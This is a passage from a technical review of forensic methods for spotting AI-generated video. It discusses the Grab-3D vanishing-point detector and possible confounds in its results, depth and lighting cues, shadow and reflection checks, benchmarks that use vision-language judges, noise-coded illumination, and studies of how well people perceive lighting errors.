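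| MINTIME | 0.964 | 0.702 | 0.860 | 0.721 | 0.902 |
| XCLIP | 0.917 | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.837 | 0.827 |
| D3 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.766 | 0.870 | 0.825 |
| NPR | 0.844 | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.745 | 0.828 |
| STIL | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.720 | 0.656 | 0.782 |

(Chen and colleagues define AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve. But they list average precision, which summarises that same curve, separately and with different values, so these are probably AUCs of the usual kind.)

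Grab-3D has the best score in every column. The other detectors were retrained on the same clips, except D3, which needs no training. Two of the stronger ones, TALL and MINTIME, were designed for manipulated faces, so they are at a disadvantage on videos of empty rooms. Grab-3D makes more mistakes at a fixed threshold than you would expect from its AUCs. Its F1 score was 0.973 on the familiar generators but only 0.788 on Sora 2.

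The researchers then removed parts of the detector and measured the average AUC on the four unfamiliar generators. It fell from 0.952 to 0.949 without the frame differences, to 0.940 without the residuals and to 0.938 without the geometric attention. F1 fell more, by 3 to 6 percentage points. The parts meant to detect unstable geometry add little to the ranking of clips, so most of the performance must come from the 21 numbers, which every version received. Those numbers can reflect any consistent difference between the two sets of clips.

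Chen and colleagues conclude that vanishing points move smoothly in real clips and jitter, drift or change direction suddenly in generated ones. Their example trajectories show this pattern, but the real and generated clips also differed in several other ways that could produce it.

### Other possible causes of the jitter

The detector samples 80 evenly spaced frames from up to 5 seconds of each clip. The last column below gives the approximate number of frames available to sample.

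| Source | Resolution | Frames per second | Frames available |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARKitScenes (real) | 640 × 480 | 30 | 150 |
| NYU Depth V2 (real) | 640 × 480 | 16 | 80 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1280 × 720 | 16 | 80 |
| CogVideoX | 720 × 480 | 8 | 40 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1024 × 576 | 8 | 24 |
| Sora 2 | 1280 × 768 | 30 | 120 |
| Gen-4 | 1280 × 768 | 24 | 96–120 |
| Veo 3 | 1280 × 768 | 24 | 120 |

The program presumably uses each frame of a CogVideoX clip twice to get 80 frames. If the camera turns steadily at 8 degrees per second, a clip that already has 80 frames shows a turn of 0.5 degrees at every step, but the CogVideoX clip alternates between 0 and 1 degree. The camera's apparent acceleration is therefore never zero, even if the generator drew every frame perfectly. Stable Video Diffusion's frames would appear three or four times each, with a jump after every group.

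Frame rate can't explain everything, because a Wan clip has exactly 80 frames, so no frames have to be repeated. Most of the real clips come from ARKitScenes, where the program has to skip frames, usually one at a time but sometimes none, so their steps are slightly uneven and those of the Wan clips are not. A classifier could still use this difference to tell the two sources apart, but the difference wouldn't make the generated clips look jittery.

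Resolution could affect which edges the program uses. If its edge detector accepts any edge longer than, say, 40 pixels, the shortest edge spans a sixteenth of the width of a real frame but only a thirty-second of a Wan frame. The Wan frame would then contribute many small edges, such as the spines of books, which point less reliably towards a vanishing point than the long edges of a wall. The shape of the frame is an even simpler way to tell the clips apart, since all of the real clips and none of the generated ones are 4:3.

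The intrinsics are a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues had calibration data for the real cameras, but a generated clip has no camera, so they gave it the intrinsics of the real clip it was paired with, adjusted for resolution. A generator that received only a written description had no information about that focal length. Suppose its picture fits a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the assigned value is 700. Near the image centre, a one-pixel error in the vanishing point then shifts the computed direction by 0.082 degrees instead of 0.057, so ordinary measurement noise looks 43% larger. Two sets of edges at right angles to each other, with vanishing points 1,000 pixels either side of the centre, would appear to be 110 degrees apart. After the camera turned by 10 degrees, that angle would appear to be 109 degrees, so the room would seem to have changed shape.

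The program also uses different formulas to convert vanishing points into directions, d = K_ref⁻¹K_t x for real clips and d = K_ref⁻¹x for generated ones. K_t holds the camera intrinsics for one frame, and K_ref holds their median over the real clip. If x is a pixel position in both formulas, K_ref⁻¹ and K_t nearly cancel for a real clip and leave roughly the pixel position itself. Moving a vanishing point from 500 to 517 pixels right of the centre would then change the direction by 0.8 degrees in a generated clip but by only 0.004 degrees in a real one, making real footage look about 200 times steadier. But if x in the first formula is a direction already calculated using K_t, then K_t cancels completely and the two formulas agree. The researchers describe this step as mapping "each direction", which fits the second reading better, but only their code could confirm it.

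Finally, all the real clips come from two collections in which people filmed rooms so that a computer could reconstruct them, while the prompts asked the generators for a camera that "moves smoothly to explore the whole space". The camera may therefore move quite differently in the real and generated clips. The test on unfamiliar generators doesn't address this because it kept the same two sources of real clips, so a detector that had merely learned to recognise ARKitScenes, one of those sources, would pass.

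Comparing Grab-3D with the rival detectors partly checks whether repeated frames and camera habits explain its results. The rivals trained on the same clips and could have exploited the same cues, yet they did worse. Grab-3D's advantage must therefore come from something only it uses. This could be the geometry of the scene, but it could also be the borrowed intrinsics.

Other motion-based detectors have failed when researchers removed differences of this kind. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) cites a study by Michels and colleagues in which three of four detectors had relied on differences in preprocessing and the amount of movement. All three did no better than chance on a rebalanced set of clips. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes a detector that uses what remains of a frame after accounting for motion. In a pilot with 32 pairs of clips, reducing the frame rate from 30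 to 10 frames per second lowered the AUC of its main measure from 0.84 to 0.50.

### A control for the vanishing-point result

The easiest control would be to take existing real clips that were not used to train Grab-3D and process them exactly like generated ones: crop them to a wide picture, enlarge them, reduce the frame rate to 8 frames per second, use the intrinsics of a different real clip and apply the formula for generated clips. The geometry would still come from a real camera in a real room. If Grab-3D labelled these clips as generated, it would be responding to the processing. Changing one step at a time could then show which steps cause the error.

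A full control would give every clip the same aspect ratio, resolution, frame rate and compression before training, and would use one program to estimate the focal length from the picture for both real and generated clips. The real test clips would come from a source not used in training, such as people's phones.

Matching the camera's movement is harder, but *NRG-Twins* (2026) shows one way to do it. It pairs real clips with generated ones and gives the generator several frames from the real clip, which keeps the camera path in the generated clip close to the original. If Grab-3D's AUC stayed near 0.95 on clips prepared this way, the jitter would almost certainly come from the generators.

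Parts of this are already common in larger benchmarks. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) uses 140,000 clips with standardised resolution, frame rate and bitrate, because detectors could use differences in all three as shortcuts in existing collections. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) converts every clip to H.264, a common compression format.

### Combining depth with appearance and motion

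Finding vanishing points requires straight edges, which many videos lack. *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses estimated depth as a more general measure of geometry. It trains one classifier on depth maps, one on optical flow and one on image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The training set had 6,946 stock clips from the website Pexels and an equal number that Stable Video Diffusion generated from frames of those clips. The table shows the percentage of test clips each classifier labelled correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

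| Classifier | Stable Video Diffusion (familiar) | Sora | Pika | Gen-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 96.8% | 72.0% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| Motion | 86.6% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Depth | 92.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| All three combined | – | 81.3% | 83.0% | 82.0% |

Depth was the best single cue for Sora. Appearance and motion together reached 74.0%, and adding depth gained 7 points, although the set had only 75 Sora clips. For the unfamiliar generators, the real clips also came from a different website, Pixabay, which makes the test stricter than Grab-3D's.

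The published version, *How Far are AI-generated Videos from Simulating the 3D Visual World* (2025), trains a single network on 80,000 pairs of clips. The researchers gave the real training clips the same resolution and number of frames as the generated ones, which removes two of the doubts about Grab-3D. As a detector, the network averaged 73% accuracy across seven newer generators, ranging from 56% to 83%.

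Chang and colleagues also tested whether their scores reflect accurate geometry. They generated video versions of real scenes, reconstructed both the real and generated versions in 3D, and compared the quality of the reconstructions. The combined score correlated with the result of this comparison at 0.76, the appearance score at 0.72, the motion score at 0.67 and the depth score at only 0.31. The depth classifier may therefore recognise generated clips largely by features of their depth maps that have little to do with whether the scene is geometrically consistent. The test covered only 15 scenes, and only generated clips good enough to reconstruct.

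*CAM-VFD* (Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) also uses appearance, motion and depth, but it looks for contradictions between them, such as an object whose apparent shape doesn't match its depth. It uses attention to compare the appearance of the frames with summaries of their motion and depth. After training on videos from four generators, the detector was 95.3% accurate on videos from four other generators and new real footage, compared with 83.3% for the best rival.

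Depth contributes modestly to the detector's accuracy. On clips from one familiar generator, depth alone gave an accuracy of 82%, appearance 86% and motion 93%. Appearance and motion together reached 98.0%, and adding depth raised this to 99.9%. The detector also averages the depth features over all the sampled frames, which discards the order of the frames, so this part of it can't detect whether a room keeps its shape as the camera moves.

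Elkhodary and colleagues measured the contradictions separately on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated clips. The generated clips averaged 0.242 and the real ones 0.160, with standard deviations of about 0.12. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the contradictions alone would give an AUC of about 0.69. The whole detector has an AUC of 0.966 on the same benchmark, so it must depend mostly on information other than these contradictions.

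### Why Farid's own video detector doesn't use geometry

Farid has long worked on physics-based cues, but he and Boháček chose a different method for generated videos of people in *Human Action CLIPs* (2024). They had first planned to fit a 3D model to each person's body and look for implausible movements. They couldn't do this reliably for the full range of poses, or when something hid part of the body. They also wanted to avoid low-level pixel traces, which resizing or recompressing a video can easily destroy.

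The researchers then used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. A simple classifier uses the embedding of each frame to label it as real or generated, and the clip gets the label given to most of its frames. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 3,100 clips from seven generators and 100 stock videos of the same actions, such as dancing or folding laundry.

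The basic version was 96.9% accurate, and a version with a retrained CLIP reached 99.2%. When the researchers left one generator out of the training set, accuracy on that generator was still between 91.9% and 96.7%. Reducing the bitrate to a tenth lowered the basic version's accuracy only to 92.3%. Accuracy fell to 93.8% at half the original resolution and 72.8% at a quarter, so the embeddings evidently depend on some fine detail.

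An analyst can't explain the classifier's result as easily as one based on physics. Boháček and Farid say they don't fully understand which properties of the embeddings reveal a generated clip. The classifier judges each frame separately, so it can't be relying on movement.

The detector also has trouble with unfamiliar real footage. In tests on webcam recordings of people talking, it recognised only 15% of the authentic ones as real. It labelled only 39% of clips from a computer game as fake. A geometric detector might do no better on the game clips, because a game engine calculates perspective correctly.

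### Compressed clips and moving people

Most videos an analyst has to judge have passed through social media, and many show people. Chen and colleagues report no test of Grab-3D on recompressed clips, and they say its performance on scenes with moving objects needs further validation. As a first step, they blanked out blocks of the frames to imitate the gaps that removing people would leave. Performance fell only slightly until the blocks covered more than 40% to 60% of each frame.

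This is encouraging, but a person walking through a room also hides a doorway in one frame and reveals it in the next, so the program keeps switching edges, and the vanishing points may jitter in real footage too. Chang and colleagues found that their own detector was 69.6% accurate on clips with mixed movement when trained only on static scenes, compared with 77.7% when trained on both static and moving ones. Training only on indoor clips caused a similar loss of accuracy on a mixture of indoor and outdoor clips. Grab-3D's training clips were both static and indoor.

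A program can also separate moving objects from the background. To score generators, Dou and colleagues test only the background, while Xue and colleagues also measure how foreground objects move. Xue and colleagues report that heavy compression affects their measurements mildly.

The detectors that combine geometry with other information hold up fairly well under compression. Strong H.264 compression reduced CAM-VFD's accuracy from 99.7% to 91.6% on clips from CogVideo and from 90.2% to 83.9% on clips from Stable Video Diffusion. Strong motion blur reduced accuracy more, to 86.0% and 76.7%. Elkhodary and colleagues didn't test the depth features separately, so these figures don't show whether the geometric part holds up on its own. Compression barely affected the full detector in *Latent Advection Deficit*, whose AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.842.

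A single round of compression is milder than the repeated compression a clip undergoes when people download and repost it several times. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) introduces a benchmark that varies the number of rounds, which earlier benchmarks hadn't done systematically. The benchmark also removes file metadata and gives all clips the same resolution, so a detector can't use either as a shortcut.

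*MotionPhys* (2026) treats moving objects as evidence instead of removing them. The detector tracks a few points through the clip and analyses the shape of their paths over short and long periods. In its experiments, generated movement looked plausible over a few consecutive frames but became physically inconsistent over a complete action. An analyst would therefore need a clip that shows the whole action, but many generated clips last only a few seconds.

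## Shadows, lighting and reflections in generated video

The tests for three-dimensional consistency check where things are, so a clip can pass them even if its shadows imply two suns. In real footage, shadows, reflections and shading must follow the single-image rules in every frame, and the lighting also links the frames to one another. The first links described below are inferred from the same geometry rather than taken from published forensic tests, so they have no measured error rates.

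### The sun in a moving shot

The sun crosses the sky at about 15 degrees an hour, or 0.04 degrees in ten seconds. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, its image shifts by less than a pixel in that time, so an analyst can treat the sun's direction as fixed in a short clip. The sun's image, where the shadow lines meet, then behaves like a vanishing point and moves only when the camera turns.

In the earlier example of a post in sunlight, the sun's image was at (500, 500). If the camera turns 10 degrees to the right, that point should move to (297, 467). A generator that has learned what shadows look like but does not track the sun's position might leave the shadows slanting the same way in the frame. The shadow lines would then still meet at (500, 500).

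An analyst who doesn't know how far the camera turned can compare the sun with the edge of a building. Both have fixed directions, so the angle θ between them can't change:

cos θ = (K⁻¹s · K⁻¹v) / (|K⁻¹s| |K⁻¹v|)

Here s is the sun's image, v is the edge's vanishing point and K holds the camera intrinsics, as before. If the edge initially points straight ahead, the angle is 35.3 degrees before and after the turn. If the shadows stayed fixed in the frame, it would grow to 42.8 degrees.

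This check needs the right focal length. If the analyst assumes 700 pixels instead of the correct 1,000, the angle in genuine footage appears to change from 45.3 to 47.2 degrees. A drift of a degree or two therefore means little unless the focal length is well known.

Checking simpler shots doesn't require the camera's intrinsics. With a still camera, the shadow lines must keep meeting at the same pixel. If the camera turns on a tripod, four or more background points matched between two frames are enough to work out how the whole picture moves, and the sun's image must move the same way.

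Shading should follow the camera's rotation too. Of the nine lighting coefficients for an object, the zeroth-order one should stay the same when the camera turns, while the three first-order ones form a vector that should rotate without changing length. Automatic exposure multiplies all nine by the same factor, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction.

### Shadows that follow their objects

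If the camera stays still and someone carries the post 2 metres to the right, its top moves to (200, −50) and the tip of its shadow to (125, −188). The line through them still passes through (500, 500). Each frame adds another shadow constraint on the same sun, so one moving object can supply as many lines as a row of lamp posts in a photograph. Those lines are weaker evidence than the same number from separate objects, because an analyst who matches the wrong points will probably repeat the mistake in every frame.

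A shadow can also lag behind the person casting it. If someone walks at 1.4 metres per second in a video at 25 frames per second, a shadow five frames late falls 28 centimetres behind. In this example, its line misses the sun's image by 109 pixels, although a viewer might not notice the lag.

A stationary object's shadow stays still on the ground, so an analyst can match the shadow's corners between frames, just like the corners of floor tiles, and check whether they satisfy the epipolar constraint. A shadow that moves across the pavement while the camera is moving would usually violate the constraint.

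Ordinary explanations to exclude first include time-lapse footage, the headlights of a passing car, and a lamp mounted on the camera, which makes the light move with the camera. A cloud can soften all the shadows within a second or two, but it doesn't change their direction.

### Mirror images and highlights

If an object and a flat mirror both stay still, the object's reflection stays at a fixed position behind the mirror. When the camera moves, the reflection shifts in the picture like any other object at that depth.

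In the earlier mirror example, a point at (250, 125) had its reflection at (667, 56), and the line through them reached (1000, 0). If the camera slides half a metre to the right, the point moves to (0, 125) and its reflection to (556, 56), and the line through them still reaches (1000, 0). A generator might instead render the reflection as if it were a picture stuck to the glass. Because the glass is nearer to the camera than the point's mirror image behind it, the picture would shift too far, to (500, 56), and the line would miss (1000, 0) by 14 pixels.

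Checking the epipolar constraint won't reveal a reflection that behaves like a picture stuck to the mirror, because such a picture is also a rigid object. To find the error, an analyst has to draw lines from objects to their reflections.

Highlights slide across a curved surface as the camera moves. If the camera moves 10 degrees around a shiny ball, in the same plane as a distant lamp, the highlight slides 5 degrees around the ball, because it appears where the surface faces halfway between the lamp and the camera. A highlight that stays on the same spot of the ball is not moving as a real reflection would.

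| Check | Does it need the camera intrinsics? |
|---|---|
| Shadow lines meet at one point in each frame | No |
| The meeting point stays at one pixel when the camera is still | No |
| The meeting point moves with the background when the camera only turns | No |
| The angle between the sun and a building edge stays constant | Yes |
| Lines from objects to their reflections meet at one point | No |
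| A highlight slides correctly over a curved surface | Yes, and the surface's shape |

### Which shadows a video generator finds likely

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested what open video generators have learned about shadows without having them generate anything. The researchers rendered pairs of simple videos in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Both videos in a pair have the same camera, textures and objects, but one is physically correct and the other contains a deliberate fault.

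They added the same noise to both videos and had the generator predict it, repeating this at ten noise levels. A generator predicts noise more accurately in videos that resemble its training data, so it should do better on the correct video. The error rate is the share of pairs in which it did no better on the correct video, and random guessing would give 50%.

Two of the 12 scenarios concern shadows. In Moving Shadow, an object crosses the ground under a fixed light, although the prompt given to the generators describes a moving light. In Orbit Shadow, the camera circles an object, according to its prompt. The faults are large: the shadow vanishes, jumps to another place, has the wrong shape, flips onto the ceiling or appears without its object, or the frames are out of order.

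| Generator | Moving Shadow | Orbit Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 56.0% | 71.7% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 32.0% | 18.3% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 62.0% | 23.3% |
| Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.3% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| LTX-Video | 48.0% | 75.0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 44.0% | 38.3% |

Across all 12 generators, the average error was 45% for Moving Shadow and 39% for Orbit Shadow, both lower than the averages for solid objects, cloth and liquids, which ranged from 48% to 56%. But the generators were only slightly better than chance at rejecting a shadow on the ceiling, so they can't have learned the shadow rule precisely. CogVideoX1.5 did much worse on Moving Shadow than the earlier CogVideoX models, even though its average over all 12 scenarios was better.

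Yuan and colleagues suggest that some faulty videos are easier to predict. Removing a shadow, for instance, leaves a plainer picture. A generator could therefore have an error rate above 50% without preferring impossible shadows. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with about 50 pairs for Moving Shadow and 60 for Orbit Shadow, so a score of 60% could easily be chance.

Error rates on the test are also a poor guide to how people rate the physics of the clips these models produce. The rank correlation between the generators' error rates and people's ratings was 0.12 for Moving Shadow and 0.36 for Orbit Shadow, where 1 is perfect agreement.

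### Refilling mirrors in real footage

Mirrors allow a more direct measurement, because a researcher can hide a real reflection and compare it with the generated one. In *MirrorWorld*, Zhao, Warren and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,242 short clips of real scenes. They blanked out the mirrors, trained several systems to fill them in, and tested the systems on 100 clips from videos that were not in the training set.

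The strongest existing system was VACE, a video editor built on Wan 2.1, with a typical pixel error inside the mirror of about 21% of the full brightness range. Zhao and colleagues trained their own version to relate the mirror to the visible room and to learn how the room's contents should be rearranged in the glass, but this only lowered the error to about 20%. A newer VACE model, based on Wan 2.2, did worse than the original.

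A reflection can have a large pixel error and still be optically correct, because the generator has to invent whatever the mirror shows from outside the picture. Filling the mirrors by flipping the visible scene from left to right gave content to only 16% of their pixels.

They therefore also compared the kinds of object in the original and repainted mirrors. When VACE repainted the mirrors, 27% of the kinds of object in them appeared neither in the real reflection nor elsewhere in the scene. In one clip, VACE copied a painting from the wall and put two framed objects in the mirror. In another, it put a reflection of clothes where the position of the real clothes made one impossible.

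These false reflections were steady. VACE scored 0.026 on a measure of change between neighbouring frames that allows for motion, compared with about 0.19 for two image generators that repainted each frame separately. Someone looking for flicker could therefore miss a reflection that is wrong in the same way throughout the clip.

The researchers also asked GPT-6.1 Sol, a vision-language model, to score the geometry of the reflections out of 100. It gave VACE 78.9 and the new system 79.6. These scores look much better than the pixel comparison but can't replace it, because GPT-6.1 Sol was shown the masked and repainted videos and judged what looked plausible. As with filled-in mirrors in photographs, neither the scores nor the pixel comparison measures how often a generator gets a reflection wrong when it also generates the room.

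### Light that changes between chunks

Many video models can process only a few seconds at a time, so software splits longer videos into chunks. *LightCrafter* (Guo, Litman and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect lighting in the output of relighting systems, which change the light in an existing video, for example from noon to sunset.

In Guo and colleagues' examples from earlier systems, shadows and colours change abruptly between neighbouring frames that belong to different chunks, although the camera has barely turned. They explain that these systems determine the lighting separately for each chunk, even though the instruction is the same. Their own system first estimates the scene's shape, materials and camera path, then renders the whole video under a light that stays fixed in the scene as the camera moves. A diffusion model then makes the rendered video look realistic in windows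 of 49 frames. Neighbouring windows share 12 frames, and the program averages the model's noise predictions for those frames.

On computer-rendered test videos with known correct answers, the new system's typical pixel error was about 6% of the brightness range, compared with 9% for the best earlier system. The evidence for the jumps themselves is visual. A standard measure of agreement between neighbouring frames barely differed between systems, at 0.960 for the new one and 0.958 for the best competing system. This may be because only a few pairs of frames in a long video fall on a boundary, so one bad jump hardly affects the average.

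An analyst should therefore look at the largest changes in a clip rather than the average, and check whether they come at regular intervals. In a 16-frame-per-second video generated in chunks of 49 frames without overlap, the boundaries between chunks would fall about every three seconds. A cut or a lamp switched on can also change the light suddenly, but rarely at regular intervals.

Guo and colleagues warn that someone could use relighting to change the apparent time of day in a recording. The vanishing points and the movement of the room would still come from a real camera, so only the lighting could reveal the edit.

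### When another model judges the light

Other benchmarks cover more recent generators but rely on a vision-language model to judge whether the lighting is correct. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 world models. It has 26 cases with reflections and 8 with shadows, each lasting a minute, and Qwen3-VL-PLUS judges all of them.

For reflections, the judge first checks 12 frames together, and a clip that fails scores zero. If it passes, the judge compares eight frames with the starting image and gives each a mark from 0 to 2. If the mirror or puddle is no longer in the picture, the judge marks the frame's general visual quality instead, so frames that contain no reflection can still add to a model's score.

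All the shadow cases show a character from behind. The judge sees ten frames and passes the clip only if the expected shadow has a recognisable outline, a clear edge and the right direction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a physically correct soft shadow can fail.

In first-person scenes, which test only reflections, Nvidia's Lyra 2.0 scored highest, at 69.1 out of 100, and Google's Genie 3 scored 60.6. Four of the 12 models scored below 20. In scenes with a visible character, which include the shadow cases, the five models that support this view scored between 61.5 and 85.7. Small gaps between models mean little because there are so few cases, and because the benchmark drops clips in which a model didn't respond properly to the controls, so each model is scored on a different set.

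The judge's reliability is a bigger concern. Earlier vision-language models did little better than chance when Morita and colleagues asked them to choose between a correct shadow and a mirrored one. *GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in video. Seven annotators examined 400 convincing generated clips for 15 kinds of flaw, and 11 vision-language models then looked for the same flaws in eight frames of each clip.

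The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.19 on lighting and shadows, and from 0.07 to 0.23 on reflection, refraction and parallax. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.68 on texture and 0.70 on consistency between frames, but only 0.08 on lighting. GPT-5 had one of the two best lighting scores, at 0.19.

F1 is low partly because rare flaws are hard to flag without false alarms. If 5% of clips had a lighting flaw, a model that flagged half the clips at random would score about 0.09. Lighting flaws may well be rare in this collection, because Zou and colleagues chose to keep clips with realistic optics. Annotators labelled the clips by eye, so they too could have missed a shadow 20 degrees out of line. Newer models may do better, but researchers should test a model on shadows with known errors before relying on it in a benchmark.

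Human labels don't give a rate of physical errors either. In *Skyra*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark visible flaws in generated clips shown beside real counterparts. One of the scheme's eight main classes, "Color/Light Anomaly", covers both odd colours and odd light. The scheme groups this class with texture and other flaws in visual quality, and puts violations of physical laws in a separate group. The share of clips in this class doesn't measure how many have impossible shadows, because the class includes strange tints and might leave out a crisp shadow at the wrong angle.

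### The measurement still needed

None of these studies systematically applies Farid's shadow, reflection or spherical-harmonic tests to clips from current video generators. The closest measure is a shading error that Zhao and colleagues calculated from estimated surface normals inside the mirrors. The error was 39.0 for VACE and 36.6 for their system, but calculating it requires comparing the repainted mirror with the original footage, which an analyst with a disputed clip wouldn't have.

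A basic version of the shadow test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could generate a few dozen clips of people walking across a sunny square, film the same scene with real cameras, and have the same analysts draw wedges in both without knowing which is which. The share of real clips that failed would be the false-alarm rate. Comparing results from the first frame of each clip with results from the whole clip would also show whether extra frames reveal more errors.

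### Putting a code into the lamps

Another approach is to prepare the scene before filming. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael and colleagues (2025) add a faint flicker to real lamps. The flicker looks like random noise but follows a secret code, and every camera in the room records it.

In simplified form, suppose a lamp's brightness at time t is its normal level multiplied by 1 + c(t), where the code c(t) jumps between +0.02 and −0.02. If the lamp contributes L to a pixel and everything else contributes B, the pixel's brightness is

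y(t) = B + L(1 + c(t))

An analyst who knows the code multiplies each reading by c(t), averages the products over many frames and divides by the average of c(t)². Everything unrelated to the code averages out, which leaves approximately L, the lamp's contribution to the pixel. Doing this for every pixel produces a rough picture of the scene lit only by that lamp.

If someone pastes a person into the video without adding the right flicker, that part of the recovered picture won't match the video. Cutting out a spoken sentence breaks the sequence of the code, and a wholly generated clip of the same room doesn't contain the code. A forger can't work out the code from the laws of optics, as they could a missing shadow line.

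The method protects only scenes lit by coded lamps. Someone has to control the lamps, keep the code secret and record when it was running, which is realistic at a press conference but not when a passer-by films a street accident. In bright daylight, a coded lamp contributes little to each pixel, so the analyst needs more frames to recover its picture. A missing code isn't evidence of forgery in footage from anywhere else, because ordinary lamps and the sun don't carry one.

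## How people and forensic analysts use these cues

Most people who see a suspicious picture online look at it for a few seconds and decide whether it is real, without drawing lines on it to check the geometry. Psychologists and graphics researchers have tested how well this works, mostly with edited photographs and computer-rendered scenes rather than AI-generated images.

### What viewers notice about lighting

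In an early experiment in 2005, Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha showed people groups of identical objects, one of which was lit from a different direction. People found the odd one easily when all the objects faced the same way but did worse when the objects faced different ways, as Lopez-Moreno, Sundstedt and colleagues explain in *Measuring the perception of light inconsistencies* (2010). Among cubes that all face the same way, the odd one has its dark side in a different place, so a viewer can pick it out without working out where the light is.

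Lopez-Moreno and colleagues tested how large a lighting error has to be before people notice it. They showed 55 people pictures of eight rounded, abstract objects and asked them to find the one with the wrong lighting. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people did no better than that for errors of up to about 20 degrees, or 30 degrees when both lights were in front of the objects. Participants spent about 15 seconds on each picture, so haste doesn't explain the result. Those with an artistic background gave about 15% more correct answers.

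Inconsistent lighting was harder to spot in photographs. The researchers photographed eight real objects and replaced two of them with versions lit from 30 degrees to one side. Of 25 viewers, 36% found one of the two, slightly fewer than the 41% expected from guessing. In another photograph, with only one wrongly lit object, 60 viewers began to beat chance when the lighting direction differed by somewhere between 30 and 40 degrees. None of these scenes had clear shadows on the ground, which would have given viewers another clue.

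Tan, Lalonde and colleagues (2015), in *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes*, found no fixed threshold at which people notice mismatched lighting on buildings. They took webcam pictures and replaced one building with the same building at a different time of day. Five people looked at 240 pictures, a quarter of them unaltered, and had up to 10 seconds to call each one real or fake. They were right 68% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by calling every picture fake. They called about 67% of the composites and 28% of the genuine pictures fake. For the same two times of day, all five noticed the mismatch in one scene and none did in another.

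Fourteen people then compared rendered views of Trinity College Dublin and a nearby street. Each trial had two correct pictures and one in which the sun was in the wrong place for one building. People easily noticed some errors of 30 degrees but missed some of 90 degrees, the largest tested. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the buildings' flat walls. A whole wall goes dark if a small change in the sun's position stops it shining on that wall, while a larger change that keeps the sun on the same side of the wall may affect its brightness much less. So the range of 30 to 40 degrees is a rough guide for small, mostly rounded objects, and viewers may notice smaller errors on buildings.

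### Shadows, reflections and whole pictures

In his 2015 essay, Farid observes that most people can tell that the sun is somewhere to the right of a street scene but can't place it precisely, even though the picture contains plenty of information about the sun's position. As evidence, he cites experiments he published with Mary Bravo in 2010, in which people viewed simple rendered scenes with correct or impossible shadows and reflections. Almost everyone noticed shadows that ran in opposite directions, but people did little better than guessing when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room.

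Telling people where to look helps only a little. In a series of online experiments from 2019, 102 people judged whether one marked lamppost in a rendered city had a shadow consistent with the others. They were told to assume a single light, and each picture had enough other shadows to locate the sun by drawing lines. They answered correctly 61% of the time and accepted more than half of the wrong shadows. Other participants, who could rotate the shadow themselves, put it within 10 degrees of the right position only about half the time.

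Other groups judged whether a street sign's reflection in a building matched the rest of the scene. The table shows how far, on average, the line from the sign to its reflection pointed away from the correct vanishing point.

| Average error | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 79 | 50% |
| 2.4° | 120 | 62% |
| 3.5° | 97 | 73% |

Guessing would again give 50%. The scenes with the smallest error also had a more distant vanishing point, which may have made them harder.

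Results are similar for ordinary edited photographs. Schetinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images*, collected 17,208 answers from nearly 400 people on 177 authentic and altered pictures. Anyone who called a picture altered had to click on the evidence, so a lucky guess usually didn't count. People were right 58% of the time and identified only 46.5% of the altered pictures. These figures imply that they flagged about 28% of the authentic ones, the same share as Tan and colleagues' five viewers.

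### Why measuring works better than looking

Ostrovsky and colleagues suggested that people had no evolutionary reason to learn to detect inconsistent lighting. Someone picking up a stone needs to know how the light falls on that stone, and in nature the sun always shines on neighboring stones from the same direction.

An analyst can measure shadows instead of depending on that ability. If a lamppost's shadow is 200 pixels long and points 10 degrees in the wrong direction, its tip is 35 pixels from where it should be. Many of the participants who could turn the shadow accepted an error that large. Someone who marks the tip to within 2 pixels and draws a line from it through the top of the lamppost will usually find the error.

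Analysts have a smaller advantage over viewers when judging shading. Most of the lighting errors that Giroux and colleagues measured are too small for a viewer to notice, but many are also too close to an analyst's measurement error to count as evidence.

These errors probably also persist because people are bad at noticing them. Developers often judge an image generator by asking people which pictures look better, and a misdrawn counter edge that nobody notices doesn't lower the model's rating. A forger who checks a picture by eye before posting it will miss the same errors.

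Casual inspection can also lead people to mistake genuine photographs for fakes. Someone who has heard that AI gets shadows wrong may call a photograph fake because two shadows aren't parallel, but perspective makes the shadows of parallel posts converge or spread apart in most photographs. Inspection is still useful for finding a place to measure, such as a shadow that seems detached from its object.

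### Farid's picture of four prisoners

In the TED talk *How To Spot Fake AI Photos*, Farid (2025) asked the audience to imagine being a senior military officer. A message on social media claims that four soldiers have been captured and will die in ten minutes unless the officer meets demands. The only evidence is a grainy photograph of four people kneeling in a dim room with their hands behind their backs, in front of a figure in uniform.

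Farid started with the noise residual, the fine grain left when a program separates it from the rest of the picture. A camera's grain comes from light striking an electronic sensor, while a diffusion model produces its picture by removing noise step by step. Farid showed the residuals from a photo of a real dog and a generated image of one, and they looked much the same by eye.

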